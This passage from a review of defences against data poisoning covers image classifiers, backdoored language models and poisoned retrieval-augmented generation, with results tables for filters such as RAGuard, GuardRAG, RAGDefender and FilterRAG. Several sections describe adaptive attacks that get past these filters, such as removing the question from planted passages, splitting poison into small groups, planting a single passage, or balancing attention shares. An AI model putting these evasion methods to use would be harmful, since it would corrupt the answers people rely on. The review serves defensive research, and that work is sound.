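The last factor describes how each pixel affects the gradient of the picture's loss with respect to the weights $\theta$. The middle factor, the inverse of the matrix $H_\theta$ of second derivatives of the training loss, converts that effect into a lasting change in the weights. The first factor converts the change in the weights into a change in the validation loss. HINT selects the half of the training pictures with the most influence, then moves their pixels by at most about 16 steps in the direction that should lower the validation loss. It updates these changes three times during training on CIFAR-10.

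Van and colleagues compared HINT with Friendly Noise, the EPIC filter and ATDA, which trains on pictures altered to mislead the network. They ran five trials of each of four targeted attacks. The table gives the total number of successes and the lowest and highest clean accuracy across the attacks.

| Defence | Successful attacks, of 20 | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 87.5–93.7% | 27 min |
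| HINT | 3 | 87.2–93.0% | 40 min |
| Friendly Noise | 6 | 78.3–89.5% | 40 min |
| EPIC | 9 | 86.7–90.4% | 52 min |
| ATDA | 14 | 87.5–93.6% | 96 min |

With so few trials, the difference between three and six successes could easily be due to chance. HINT's advantage over Friendly Noise in accuracy is more convincing. On unpoisoned data, training with HINT gave 93.6% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for Friendly Noise and 93.9% for ordinary training.

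HINT also worked when Van and colleagues altered every training picture with one of four attacks meant to lower the classifier's overall accuracy. Accuracy was 49% with ordinary training and 91% with HINT.

HINT needs no poison labels, but it can do this only because it has the 1,000 validation pictures, which Van and colleagues kept free of poison. Zeng and colleagues found that a little poison in such a reference set can disable other defences. Van and colleagues did not test HINT with poisoned validation pictures, and they left backdoors to future work.

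### Simulating poison during training

Adversarial training usually protects a finished network from altered inputs. At each step, the developer alters the training pictures to fool the network as it stands, and trains it to classify them correctly anyway. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), by Geiping, Fowl and others, adapts this idea to poisoned training data. The training loop works roughly as follows:

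1. Take a batch of training pictures and choose part of it, at random, to act as poison. The other pictures act as the attacker's targets.
2. Run a poisoning attack on the current network, altering the chosen pictures slightly so that learning from them would make it misclassify the targets.
3. Train the network on the altered pictures and the targets together, all with their correct class labels.
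4. Repeat with the next batch.

The network is thus trained to classify the targets correctly while poison pushes it towards misclassifying them. Nobody has to find the real poison, which may be anywhere in the data.

In the second step, the defender has to choose which attack to simulate. To prepare for Witches' Brew, the defender would alter pictures so that they push the weights as a mislabelled target would. For the attack of Shafahi and colleagues, the defender would move the pictures' embeddings close to the target's. For a backdoor, the defender has to decide what the trigger looks like. In every case the defender knows which pictures the simulation altered, so the synthetic poison is labelled even though the real data have no poison labels.

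The method works well when the guess is right. Liu and colleagues included it in their tests with Witches' Brew, at three strengths that differ in how much of each batch the method poisons.

| Share of each batch poisoned | ASR | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | 93.3% | 2 h 39 min |
| 50% | 10% | 92.8% | 3 h 41 min |
| 75% | 0% | 91.3% | 4 h 30 min |

The weakest version lost only 0.2 points of accuracy and still reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 15%. But running an attack on every batch is slow. Friendly Noise took 37 minutes in the same comparison, and Van and colleagues found on other hardware that it takes about one and a half times as long as ordinary training. If that ratio holds here, the strongest simulation takes about eleven times as long as ordinary training.

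Simulating the wrong attack helps much less. In the same tests, Witches' Brew still succeeded 60% of the time against ordinary adversarial training, which prepares a network for altered inputs. ATDA was designed to counter attacks that lower accuracy on everything, and it raised accuracy from 49% to 89% when every CIFAR-10 training picture was altered. It was similarly weak against targeted attacks, 14 of 20 of which succeeded.

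Blending could also be seen as a crude simulation of a very unspecific attacker. This fits the results fairly well, since blending takes little computation but protects less against a well-informed attacker.

### Rewriting text for language models

There is less evidence on language models, and it is more recent. Mixup can't be applied directly to text, because averaging two sentences doesn't produce a sentence. The closest equivalent is to have another model rewrite every example before training.

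*Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) describes a method that rewrites training data with help from a collection of harmless examples. For each training example, the method finds the most similar items in that collection and gives them to the rewriting model, along with instructions to remove harmful content. The defender then fine-tunes on the rewritten text.

Halloran and Bhatt tested four models of one to eight billion parameters against five backdoor attacks. The average attack success rate, the share of prompts containing the trigger that draw out a harmful answer, fell from 75% to 31%. The reduced rate ranged from 17% for Qwen-2.5-7B to 45% for Llama-3.1-8B. In a timed example, rewriting, training and answering took 6.5 minutes instead of 4.7. Halloran and Bhatt report no loss of performance on ordinary language tasks.

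Rewriting without the harmless examples brought the average down to 40%, so nearly four-fifths of the improvement came from rewriting alone. Halloran and Bhatt prove that the examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but their theorem does not quantify the increase. Unlike plain rewriting, the full method also needs a clean reference set, because its examples must be harmless.

These backdoors make the model give openly harmful answers, which a rewriting model can recognise and tone down. Draganov and colleagues tested paraphrasing on poison with no visible harm. They had another model paraphrase every example in their datasets, but the model trained on the paraphrases still acquired the preference for Stalin or Catholicism. Their attack does not seem to depend on exact wording.

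### Planting a second backdoor

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes MB-Defense, a two-stage method that plants backdoors in a language model to help remove an attacker's. The defender first adds four triggers to the training data, each in 1% of the examples and paired with a meaningless string of words. The model learns these backdoors along with the attacker's. Kim and Lee expect it to represent them all internally in much the same way, as a trigger followed by odd behaviour, so that removing the defender's backdoors will also remove the attacker's.

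The second stage fine-tunes the model on 128 examples that somebody has checked by hand, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = CE(x, y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x_d)}{\pi(y_d \mid x_d)}\right).$$

Here $x$ is an instruction, $y$ is its normal answer, $x_d$ is the same instruction with one of the defender's triggers, and $y_d$ is the meaningless answer. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second term rewards the model for giving the normal answer a higher probability $\pi$ than the meaningless one when the trigger is present. The function $\sigma$ maps the ratio to a value between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this reward.

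Unlike most simulated attacks, this one was tested by Kim and Lee against other kinds of trigger. The defender's triggers were all pairs of letters. The attacker used a rare token, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure, or another model's writing style, and taught the target model to answer rudely or to refuse. The table gives the share of 218 test instructions that Llama2-7B answered rudely, as judged by GPT-4o.

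| Attacker's trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on the 128 clean examples only | MB-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 83.5% | 80.3% | 0.9% |
| Sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Fixed sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 0.5% |
| Writing style | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0% |

The middle column is a control. Clean examples alone removed the writing-style backdoor but barely affected the other three, so the improvement on those three came from the defender's own poison. The results for rude answers were equally good on Qwen3-8B, where no trigger worked more than 0.5% of the time.

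Qwen3-8B lost more of its ability to follow ordinary instructions than Llama2-7B did. Qwen3-8B followed 90% of them correctly when trained on clean data and 77% to 81% after an attack and MB-Defense, although much of that loss came from the attack itself. Llama2-7B followed 58% correctly when trained on clean data and 51% to 55% after an attack and MB-Defense.

This is good evidence that synthetic poison can protect against triggers the defender did not foresee. However, the attacker had poisoned a fifth of the data in every test, and a backdoor planted with a few hundred documents might be represented too weakly inside the model to merge with the defender's. All of the attacks also paired a trigger with a response, a pattern that the poison of Draganov and colleagues does not need. *P2P* (2025) also plants controllable backdoors in fine-tuning data to override an attacker's, so more than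 one group has proposed this approach, but both methods prepare a model only for backdoors.

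## Filtering retrieved passages by their wording, grouping or attention

Several filters defend against retrieval-time poisoning by screening retrieved passages before they reach the generator. These filters are not trained on labelled poison. They score each passage by its wording, its similarity to the other passages, or its influence on the generator's attention weights.

### Odd wording and repeated text

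A language model assigns each word a probability, given the words before it. Perplexity measures how improbable the words of a passage are on average. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, compute it for a passage $R$ as

$$f(R) = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i} \log p(r_i \mid r_{0:i-1}),$$

where $r_i$ is the $i$-th word and $|R|$ is the number of words. If the model gives every word a probability of one in ten, the score is 2.3. At one in a thousand it is 6.9. (Strictly, perplexity is the exponential of this score, but both put passages in the same order.) The filter deletes any passage that scores above a cut-off.

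Perplexity filtering works best against poison built by an algorithm that swaps words until the passage's embedding matches the question, because the result is partly gibberish. One version of PoisonedRAG builds its poison this way, but the basic version uses fluent text written by GPT-4, with perplexity in the same range as clean passages. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports tests of both versions. With a strict cut-off, word-swapped poison succeeded on 6% of questions in one test, while fluent poison succeeded on 64% in one dataset and 98% in another. With a looser cut-off, word-swapped poison succeeded on 94% and fluent poison on 100%.

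In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) set a filter's cut-off so that about 1% of clean retrieved passages should exceed it. The filter missed all of PoisonedRAG's passages for Natural Questions. The same kind of filter missed only 6% of the poison they generated from PoisonedRAG's template for a medical collection, so the outcome depends on who wrote the poison and what clean text surrounds it.

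Zou and colleagues deleted exact copies from the collection, and PoisonedRAG's attack success rate stayed the same in all six of their tests. The attack plants five passages for each target question, but GPT-4 had worded each one differently, so the filter did not catch them.

A filter that also deletes near-duplicates did somewhat better in Kumar and Sahaym's tests, but still missed 68% of the poison. It did even that well because the code for PoisonedRAG puts the target question at the start of every planted passage, which helps the retriever find the passages but also makes them resemble one another. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from the passages, the filter missed 99%.

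### Perplexity combined with similarity to the question

Cheng and colleagues try to improve on plain perplexity with a filter called RAGuard, which is unrelated to the 2026 system of the same name that leaves out one passage at a time. It retrieves 15 passages instead of five and splits each into two halves. It then deletes a passage for any of three reasons:

- The perplexity scores of the two halves differ by an unusual amount, in either direction.
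- At least one half has unusually high perplexity.
- The whole passage is unusually similar to the question.

The generator receives the five highest-ranked passages that remain. A passage counts as "unusual" if it falls below the 2.5th or above the 97.5th percentile of 1,000 texts drawn at random from the collection. Nobody has to check these texts for poison, because it is rare. With 500 planted passages among 2.7 million, a sample of 1,000 would contain no poison about five times in six.

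However, the similarity test can't work exactly as described. Retrieved passages are far more similar to the question than random texts are, so a cut-off based on random texts would delete nearly everything. Cheng and colleagues report few wrong deletions, which suggests they set the cut-off some other way. Kumar and Sahaym, who rebuilt the filter, based theirs on clean passages that the retriever had fetched.

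Cheng and colleagues tested RAGuard against the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions, MS-MARCO and HotpotQA. RAGuard missed 4% to 8% of the poisoned passages and deleted 3% to 10% of the clean ones. Plain perplexity filtering missed 41% to 59% of the poisoned passages and deleted 40% to 70% of the clean ones.

Some of their other figures are hard to reconcile with these. A version of RAGuard without the test for a high-perplexity half deleted 40% of the clean passages on Natural Questions, while the full version deleted 2.8%. Adding another reason to delete a passage can't reduce the number of deletions, so either the settings differed or one of the numbers is wrong.

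Cheng and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks, in which GPT-4 or human writers reworded the poison to look more like clean text. RAGuard missed at most 8% of it, but neither attack targeted the similarity test. A much simpler change was more effective. Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt RAGuard and tested it on PoisonedRAG's passages for Natural Questions, where it missed 19% of the poison. When they deleted only the question from the start of each passage, it missed 76%. The retriever still fetched 93% of the shortened passages, so an attacker would lose little.

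*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) describes RAGuard's effectiveness on technical collections as limited. Kumar and Sahaym had better results on specialised text, with 0% to 15% of the poison missed in medical, financial and legal collections, but in those tests too the planted passages contained the question.

### Poison that forms a cluster

Several passages that argue for the same wrong answer tend to resemble one another, even if each looks normal on its own. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, checked this on 900 attacked questions, using three attacks and three datasets. In 896 cases the planted passages were closer to one another, on average, than to the clean ones. Their filter, also called GuardRAG, uses this pattern as follows:

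1. Retrieve ten passages instead of five.
2. Remove near-duplicates. If two passages have embeddings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, keep only the higher-ranked one.
3. Measure the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour and sort these distances. Find the largest gap between two consecutive values, and set the threshold $\tau$ at the middle of the gap.
4. Merge the closest passages into clusters, and stop when the average distance between the nearest two clusters exceeds $\tau$. If $\tau$ is above 0.702, merge nothing.
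5. Score every cluster that has at least three passages, and delete the one with the highest score.

The score of cluster $C_i$ multiplies its relevance, size and compactness:

$$S_i = \cos(q, \mu_i)\cdot \log(|C_i|+1)\cdot \frac{1}{\sigma_i + \epsilon}.$$

Here $q$ is the embedding of the question, $\mu_i$ is the average embedding in the cluster, and $\sigma_i$ is the passages' average distance from $\mu_i$. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

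One example question in the paper is what title a football statistics body gave the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel in 1992. The correct answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper", but five planted passages give "World's Best Defender". Each planted passage is 0.32 to 0.36 from its nearest neighbour, while the other five passages are 0.61 to 0.95 from theirs. The largest gap runs from 0.362 to 0.611, so $\tau$ is 0.486. The planted passages merge into the only cluster, GuardRAG deletes it, and the generator then answers correctly.

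The score matters only when there is more than one cluster. As an invented variation, suppose that three clean passages also merge, with a relevance of 0.80 and an average distance of 0.26 from their centre. Their score is $0.80 \times \log 4 / 0.26 \approx 4.3$. If the planted cluster has a relevance of 0.85 and an average distance of 0.22, it scores $0.85 \times \log 6 / 0.22 \approx 6.9$, so GuardRAG deletes it and keeps the clean cluster. But the rule has no minimum score, so GuardRAG would delete the three clean passages if nobody had planted anything.

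Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG on 100 questions per dataset, planting five passages for each question. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the reply. Both the defended and undefended systems retrieved ten passages.

| Generator and dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, GuardRAG | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 30% | 8% | 73% | 84% |
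| GPT-4o, Natural Questions | 40% | 0% | 63% | 86% |
| GPT-4o, MS-MARCO | 23% | 2% | 70% | 88% |
| Llama-2-13B, HotpotQA | 77% | 6% | 30% | 88% |
| Llama-2-13B, Natural Questions | 80% | 2% | 27% | 86% |
| Llama-2-13B, MS-MARCO | 87% | 8% | 23% | 80% |

These are strong results, and they probably don't depend on the poison containing the question, since the planted passages printed in the paper don't include it. GuardRAG did worst against the word-swapped version of PoisonedRAG on MS-MARCO, where the planted passages were less tightly grouped. It removed 87% of those passages, and the attack succeeded on 16% of questions, averaged over six generators.

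Retrieving more passages gave little protection by itself. With three planted passages on HotpotQA, going from five to ten retrieved passages lowered Llama-2-13B's ASR from 76% to 74%. Clustering five passages lowered it to 8%, but accuracy was only 60% because few clean passages were left after filtering. Clustering ten passages lowered ASR to 3%, with 86% accuracy.

### Poison spread out, or planted alone

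In one of two adaptive attacks on HotpotQA with Llama-2-13B, Jiao and colleagues split the five planted passages into a group of three and a group of two with different content. ASR was 76% without a defence and 6% with GuardRAG, which removed 99% of the poison. GuardRAG deletes only one cluster, so the two groups had evidently merged. If an attacker managed to keep groups of two, two and one in separate clusters, GuardRAG would delete none of them.

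A stronger attack generated 15 candidate passages and used feedback from the filter to pick five that were less similar to each other but would still be retrieved. GuardRAG removed 72% of these poisoned passages. With GuardRAG, the attack succeeded on 23% of questions, compared with 77% without a defence, and accuracy was 64%.

An attacker can also plant fewer passages, because GuardRAG never deletes a cluster of one or two. A single planted passage gets through unless it merges with clean ones. This threat is realistic, as *DenialRAG* (2026) and *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) both deal with attacks that use one document.

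Honest passages can also resemble each other. GuardRAG's accuracy was 90% on a clean collection, but fell to 72% when Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages. With these added, the clustering step deleted an average of 3.6 passages per question. Near-identical copies did not reduce accuracy, because the duplicate filter kept one and removed the rest.

Another of their examples shows how similar genuine and planted text can be. The question asks which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted passages name Montgomery County, and four genuine ones name Lehigh County. All nine are about the same small town, and they merge into one cluster at a threshold of 0.697, just under the cap of 0.702. GuardRAG deletes all nine and leaves a page of apartment listings. The generator still answers "Lehigh County", presumably from its training data, which would not help with a question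 about recent or private information.

### Estimating how many passages are planted

RAGDefender (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025, *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*) also relies on planted passages resembling each other, but it estimates how many there are before deciding which to delete. On MS-MARCO, Kim and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.98 among planted passages and 0.31 among clean ones.

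To estimate how many passages were planted, RAGDefender divides the retrieved passages into two clusters. It also finds the five most distinctive words in the retrieved text and counts the passages that contain at least three of them. If no more than half of the passages do, it takes the size of the smaller cluster as its estimate. Otherwise it takes the size of the larger one, which lets it handle cases where most of the passages are poison.

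If the estimate is $N$, RAGDefender lists the $N(N-1)/2$ most similar pairs of passages (or one pair, if $N$ is 1). It scores each passage by adding up the squared similarities of the listed pairs that include it, then deletes the $N$ passages with the highest scores. For example, seven passages, four of them planted, might fall into clusters of four and three. If the distinctive words appear together in the four planted passages, $N$ is 4, and RAGDefender lists the six most similar pairs. Four passages form six pairs, so if the planted passages are the most alike, their pairs fill the list and RAGDefender deletes all four.

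For questions that require combining facts from several documents, RAGDefender instead makes its estimate by counting the passages whose mean and median similarity to the others are both above the overall levels. The defender therefore has to know what kind of question users will ask.

With four planted passages for every clean one on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on 89% of questions with Gemini undefended, but on only 2% with RAGDefender. Both of RAGDefender's steps are necessary. At a ratio of six to one, the attack success rate averaged 34% with the clusters alone, 52% with the pair scores alone, and 5% with both. The results also depend on the RAG design. At the same ratio, RAGDefender reduced the attack success rate from 73% to 5% in SELF-RAG, but only from 89% to 62% in BlendedRAG.

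Kim and colleagues tested several adaptive attacks on MS-MARCO with two planted passages per clean one. Making the planted passages less similar to one another gave an attack success rate of 15%, compared with 97% without a defence. Synonyms, new sentence structures and combinations of these changes gave 8% to 13%. On Natural Questions, planting separate groups of passages that supported different wrong answers gave 18%, compared with 99% without a defence. They leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

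RAGDefender has no good way to identify a single planted passage. When $N$ is 1, it picks out the two most similar passages, but the score doesn't show which to delete. If the planted passage is unlike the rest, it may be neither of the two. In the one test Kim and colleagues describe with a single planted passage, on HotpotQA with Vicuna-7B, the attack succeeded on 20% of questions.

Kumar and Sahaym ran RAGDefender's released code on PoisonedRAG's passages for Natural Questions. From sets of five planted and five clean passages, it removed 88% of the planted ones, or 83% after they deleted the question from each planted passage. RAGDefender therefore relies much less than RAGuard on planted passages containing the question. From the five highest-ranked passages, it removed only 71% of the planted ones with the question and 60% without it, along with about a quarter of the clean ones.

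### Poison that draws unusual attention

One planted passage can change the answer despite nine clean ones that contradict it only if it influences the generator far more than they do. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) look for signs of this in the attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each piece of the input as it writes each piece of the answer. They caution that these weights are only a rough guide to influence.

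Their Attention-Variance Filter first has the model produce an answer. Let $A[i,j]$ be the weight from token $i$ of the answer to token $j$ of the input, averaged over all parts of the network. The score of passage $z_t$ is

$$\mathrm{Score}_\alpha(z_t) = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in \mathrm{Top}_\alpha(z_t)} A[i,j],$$

where $\mathrm{Top}_\alpha(z_t)$ contains the $\alpha$ tokens in the passage with the highest weights. Choudhary and colleagues use 5, 10 or all of the tokens. They divide each score by the total for all passages, which gives every passage a percentage share of the attention. If the variance of these shares is above 26.2, the filter deletes the passage with the largest share and repeats the calculation. It stops when the variance is low enough or when it has deleted as many passages as the defender thinks an attacker could have planted.

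Suppose, as an invented example, that one of ten passages draws 28% of the attention and the others draw 8% each. The variance is 36, so the filter deletes the first passage. With shares of 19% and 9%, the variance is 9 and the filter deletes nothing. If the other nine shares are equal, the filter acts only when one passage exceeds about 25%. Five planted passages with equal shares could together draw about three-quarters of the attention without pushing the variance over the limit. The filter is therefore suited to a small amount of poison, unlike GuardRAG, which is suited to a large amount.

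The main tests used ten passages, one of them planted. The table gives results on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, with all tokens counted. In the prompt-injection attack, the planted passage contains an instruction for the model to give a certain answer. Because GPT-4o's attention weights are not public, Choudhary and colleagues used those of Mistral-7B.

| Generator | ASR of PoisonedRAG, without and with filter | ASR of prompt injection, without and with filter | Accuracy with no attack, without and with filter |
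|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23% → 9% | 27% → 2% | 72% → 64% |
| Llama 2 | 17% → 7% | 88% → 5% | 61% → 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | 29% → 6% | 14% → 3% | 71% → 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 17% → 9% | 50% → 10% | 56% → 57% |
| GPT-4o | 27% → 9% | 33% → 7% | 70% → 63% |

The number of tokens counted sometimes matters a lot. With only the top five counted, PoisonedRAG succeeded against the DeepSeek model 20% of the time with the filter and 17% without it.

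Two features of these tests probably helped the filter. Choudhary and colleagues repeated the false text twice in each planted passage to make the attack stronger, which also gave the passage more words that could draw attention. They also let the filter delete at most one passage, which was exactly the number planted and which a defender would have to guess.

Choudhary and colleagues built adaptive attacks by searching for wording that would produce the wrong answer while keeping the attention shares even. These attacks succeeded on up to 35% of questions. The researchers tried only 20 questions per dataset, because the search took up to 10,000 seconds per question and required full access to the model and the other retrieved passages. Few attackers would have that access today, though less demanding methods might be found.

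The filter also needs at least two clean passages that contain the correct answer. If only one does, the filter may delete it for drawing the most attention. GuardRAG, by contrast, deletes clean passages that agree too closely. Combining a filter for isolated poison with one for clustered poison might still help. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* reports that its defence, which works best against a single poisoned document, gave better protection against several when combined with existing filters.

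### How the cut-offs were chosen

Unlike FilterRAG, the wording filter of Edemacu and colleagues, these filters don't learn from labelled poison, but some of their settings depend on known attacks.

RAGuard's percentiles come from unlabelled text, and the Attention-Variance Filter's limit of 26.2 is the mean variance of clean RealtimeQA passages plus one standard deviation. For GuardRAG, Jiao and colleagues set the cap of 0.702 at 80% of the average distance between clean passages for 300 questions. However, they also compared clustering methods and fixed thresholds on poisoned data, and they recommend the method that did best there.

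Kim and colleagues relied on known attacks more directly. They set RAGDefender to use five distinctive words and squared similarities because these settings gave the lowest ASR on poisoned questions from Natural Questions. Average ASR stayed between 5% and 8% with the alternatives they tried, so the choice made little difference.

A cut-off set on clean data controls how many clean passages a filter deletes, but not how much poison it catches. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's passages, the share of poison that RAGuard missed quadrupled, while the share of clean passages it wrongly deleted hardly changed, from 6.5% to 6.1%. A defender who monitored only clean data would not have noticed that the filter was missing more poison.

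## Filters fitted to labelled poisoned passages

A defender who has some poisoned passages can use them to choose a filter's cut-off or to train a classifier. Edemacu and colleagues tried both, with filters called FilterRAG and ML-FilterRAG.

### Too many words from the question and answer

Because planted passages have to satisfy both the retriever and the generator, Edemacu and colleagues expected them to be crowded with words from the target question and the attacker's answer. FilterRAG doesn't know the attacker's answer, so a small language model (LLaMA-3 in the main tests) first answers the question from each retrieved passage on its own. For a question $q$, a passage $d$ and the small model's answer $a$, the score is

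$$\text{Freq-Density}(d) = \frac{\sum_{w \in (q \oplus a) \cap d} \text{Freq}(w, d)}{\text{UniqueWords}(d)}.$$

Here $q \oplus a$ is the question and answer joined, $\text{Freq}(w,d)$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs in the passage $d$, and the denominator is the number of different words in $d$. Words also match if their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.6, so "cause" matches "causes". By default, FilterRAG deletes a passage that scores 0.2 or more.

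In an invented example, the question is "Which disease does the human immunodeficiency virus cause?" and a planted passage reads "The human immunodeficiency virus causes syphilis. Doctors diagnose syphilis by testing for the virus." The small model answers "syphilis". If "the" is excluded, the words "human", "immunodeficiency" and "causes" occur once each, and "virus" and "syphilis" twice. The passage therefore has seven occurrences among ten different words, a score of 0.7, so FilterRAG deletes it. FilterRAG keeps a longer encyclopedia entry with ten such occurrences among 80 different words, which scores 0.125.

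However, the true sentence "The human immunodeficiency virus causes AIDS" would score 1.0, and FilterRAG would delete it too. The score measures how closely a passage keeps to the question, whether or not the passage is true. It also depends on length. The planted passage's seven occurrences would score only 0.12 in a passage with 60 different words. On Natural Questions, according to Kumar and Sahaym, PoisonedRAG's passages typically have 37 words and clean passages 81. FilterRAG may therefore work partly because the poisoned passages are short.

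### Choosing the threshold

Edemacu and colleagues tried five thresholds on MS-MARCO with GPT-4 as the generator. The attack success rate is the share of target questions whose replies contain the attacker's answer.

| Threshold | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison among the passages the generator receives | 0.5% | 6.5% | 23% | 54% | 76.5% |
| Attack success rate | 5% | 9% | 20% | 32% | 54% |
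| Accuracy | 62.4% | 84.0% | 76.4% | 46.2% | 28.0% |

Accuracy peaks at a threshold of 0.2 because a stricter filter deletes too many clean passages and a looser one lets in too much poison. A defender with no known poison could observe only the loss of clean passages. On a clean collection, raising the threshold only reduces that loss, so 0.5 would probably look at least as good as 0.2.

A defender could instead set the threshold on clean data, as *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) does for six detectors with 500 clean questions. However, this controls only the false positives.

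Known poison also helped in choosing how similar two words must be to count as a match. When only identical words counted, the attack succeeded on 26% of questions. Lowering the required similarity to 0.4 cut this to 5%, but accuracy fell to 49.7%. Using LLaMA-2 instead of LLaMA-3 as the small model raised the share of poison among the passages that reached the generator from 6.5% to 21.5%.

### From a threshold to a classifier

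ML-FilterRAG replaces the threshold with a trained classifier, which uses four features of each passage:

- its Freq-Density;
- the number of matching words, without dividing by the number of different words;
- its perplexity;
- the probability that the small model assigns to its own answer.

The classifier consists of many decision trees, each a series of tests such as whether the perplexity exceeds a threshold. Training on labelled passages sets the thresholds, so nobody has to choose them by hand. Edemacu and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of their three datasets.

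To get more poisoned passages, Edemacu and colleagues had GPT-4o write five per question, modelled on PoisonedRAG's five, and kept only passages that ranked among the top 15 and produced the attacker's answer. They trained the classifier on five randomly chosen poisoned passages and five clean ones, apparently for each question, and tested it on the rest. The training and test passages therefore seem to have supported the same wrong answers to the same questions, which would make the training data about as close to the attack under test as possible.

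The table gives the attack success rate and then the accuracy, with GPT-4 as the generator and PoisonedRAG's fluent passages as the poison.

| System | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison, no filter | 9%, 90.8% | 5%, 85.1% | 2%, 83.3% |
| Poison, no filter | 90%, 0% | 82.4%, 17.3% | 87%, 11.9% |
| FilterRAG | 9%, 87.0% | 9%, 84.0% | 3%, 81.8% |
| ML-FilterRAG | 9.1%, 90.5% | 6%, 84.9% | 3%, 81.0% |

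Both filters nearly restored the performance of the unpoisoned system. The trained classifier was only slightly better than the threshold, but on Natural Questions it was slightly less accurate. This comparison is a weak test of what training adds, because Edemacu and colleagues also used known poison to choose the threshold.

Accuracy fell more in other tests. The word-swapped version of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 9% of HotpotQA questions with either filter, but GPT-4's accuracy was only 73% to 75%. When LLaMA-3 was the generator and the poison was fluent, accuracy on HotpotQA was about 54% with either filter, compared with 66.5% for the unpoisoned system.

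The setting was also artificial, because the filter received exactly two poisoned and two clean passages for each question, and the generator received at most two of the remaining passages. In ordinary use, nearly every question would retrieve only clean passages, and the main concern would be what share of them the filter deletes. Edemacu and colleagues do not report this false-positive rate.

They acknowledge testing the filters only against PoisonedRAG. *InceptionRAG* (2026) reports that its attack, which spreads misleading content across several passages, kept a high success rate against FilterRAG.

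### Poison that rewrites a genuine passage

*RAGuard*, the 2026 paper that proposes the leave-one-out filter, also describes supervised classifiers. They are supporting experiments, meant to show that poison leaves a pattern a model can learn. The poison came from a language model that rewrote genuine passages by adding false statements, reversing facts or corrupting the reasoning. (The paper also uses such rewrites to train a retriever.)

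The first classifier, based on the language model BERT, used only the text of each passage. On Natural Questions, its precision was about 85% but recall was only about 23%. Half of the test passages were poisoned, so these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 4% of the clean ones.

A similar text classifier, RoBERTa, did far better on PoisonedRAG's passages. Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) compared it with their own method in *Knowledge Database or Poison Base?*, and it caught 97.7% of the poison on Natural Questions, with a false-positive rate of 6.3%. It probably did better because PoisonedRAG's passages are written from scratch to answer one question, while a rewritten passage keeps most of the wording of a genuine one.

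The second type of classifier in *RAGuard* used eight features of each retrieved passage, including its rank, its similarity to the question and how the generator's answer changed without it. The paper compares a BERT-based classifier with a simple linear one by AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. To calculate it, researchers rank the passages from most to least suspicious and record precision and recall as they move the cut-off down the list. Suppose two of five passages are poisoned and rank first and third. Precision is 1 when the cut-off reaches the first poisoned passage and 2/3 when it reaches the second, which gives an average of about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of poisoned passages in the data.

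The BERT-based classifier had an AUPRC of 0.732 and the linear one 0.377. The paper doesn't report what share of these passages was poison, but the classifiers' other scores imply about 37%. Random guessing would then give an AUPRC of about 0.37, so the linear classifier was no better than chance by this measure. The BERT-based one was better than chance, but at the cut-off used it wrongly flagged 42% of the clean passages while catching 79% of the poison.

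Three of the eight features also relied on the correct answer to the question, for instance by recording whether removing the passage turned a wrong answer into a right one. A system in use doesn't have the correct answer. The released code can leave these features out, but the paper gives no results without them.

### Reading the generator's internal activity

RevPRAG, the method of Tan and colleagues, looks at the generator's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes the prompt. A planted passage usually contradicts what the model learned in training, and Tan and colleagues expected this conflict to leave a trace. They built the detector as follows:

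1. Take 3,000 questions from a dataset and plant poison for half of them.
2. Have the generator answer each question, and record the activations of every layer at the last token of the prompt.
3. Label each record according to whether the generator gave the attacker's answer.
4. Train a second network to place records with the same label close together and records with different labels far apart.

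The detector uses a small set of labelled records to judge a new answer. Varying the size of this set between 50 and 250 records made little difference.

With Llama3-8B as the generator, RevPRAG caught 97% to 99% of poisoned answers on the three datasets and wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of correct ones. RoBERTa already caught 95% to 98% of poisoned answers, so RevPRAG's main gain was fewer false alarms. Even at these rates, false alarms would outnumber correct detections if poison were rare. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) gives the same warning about its own detector, which doesn't need poison labels.

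RevPRAG flags whole answers and doesn't identify the passage responsible. It also needs access to the model's activations, which providers of closed models seldom give. If the method depends on a conflict with the model's knowledge, it may work less well for recent or private facts that the model never learned.

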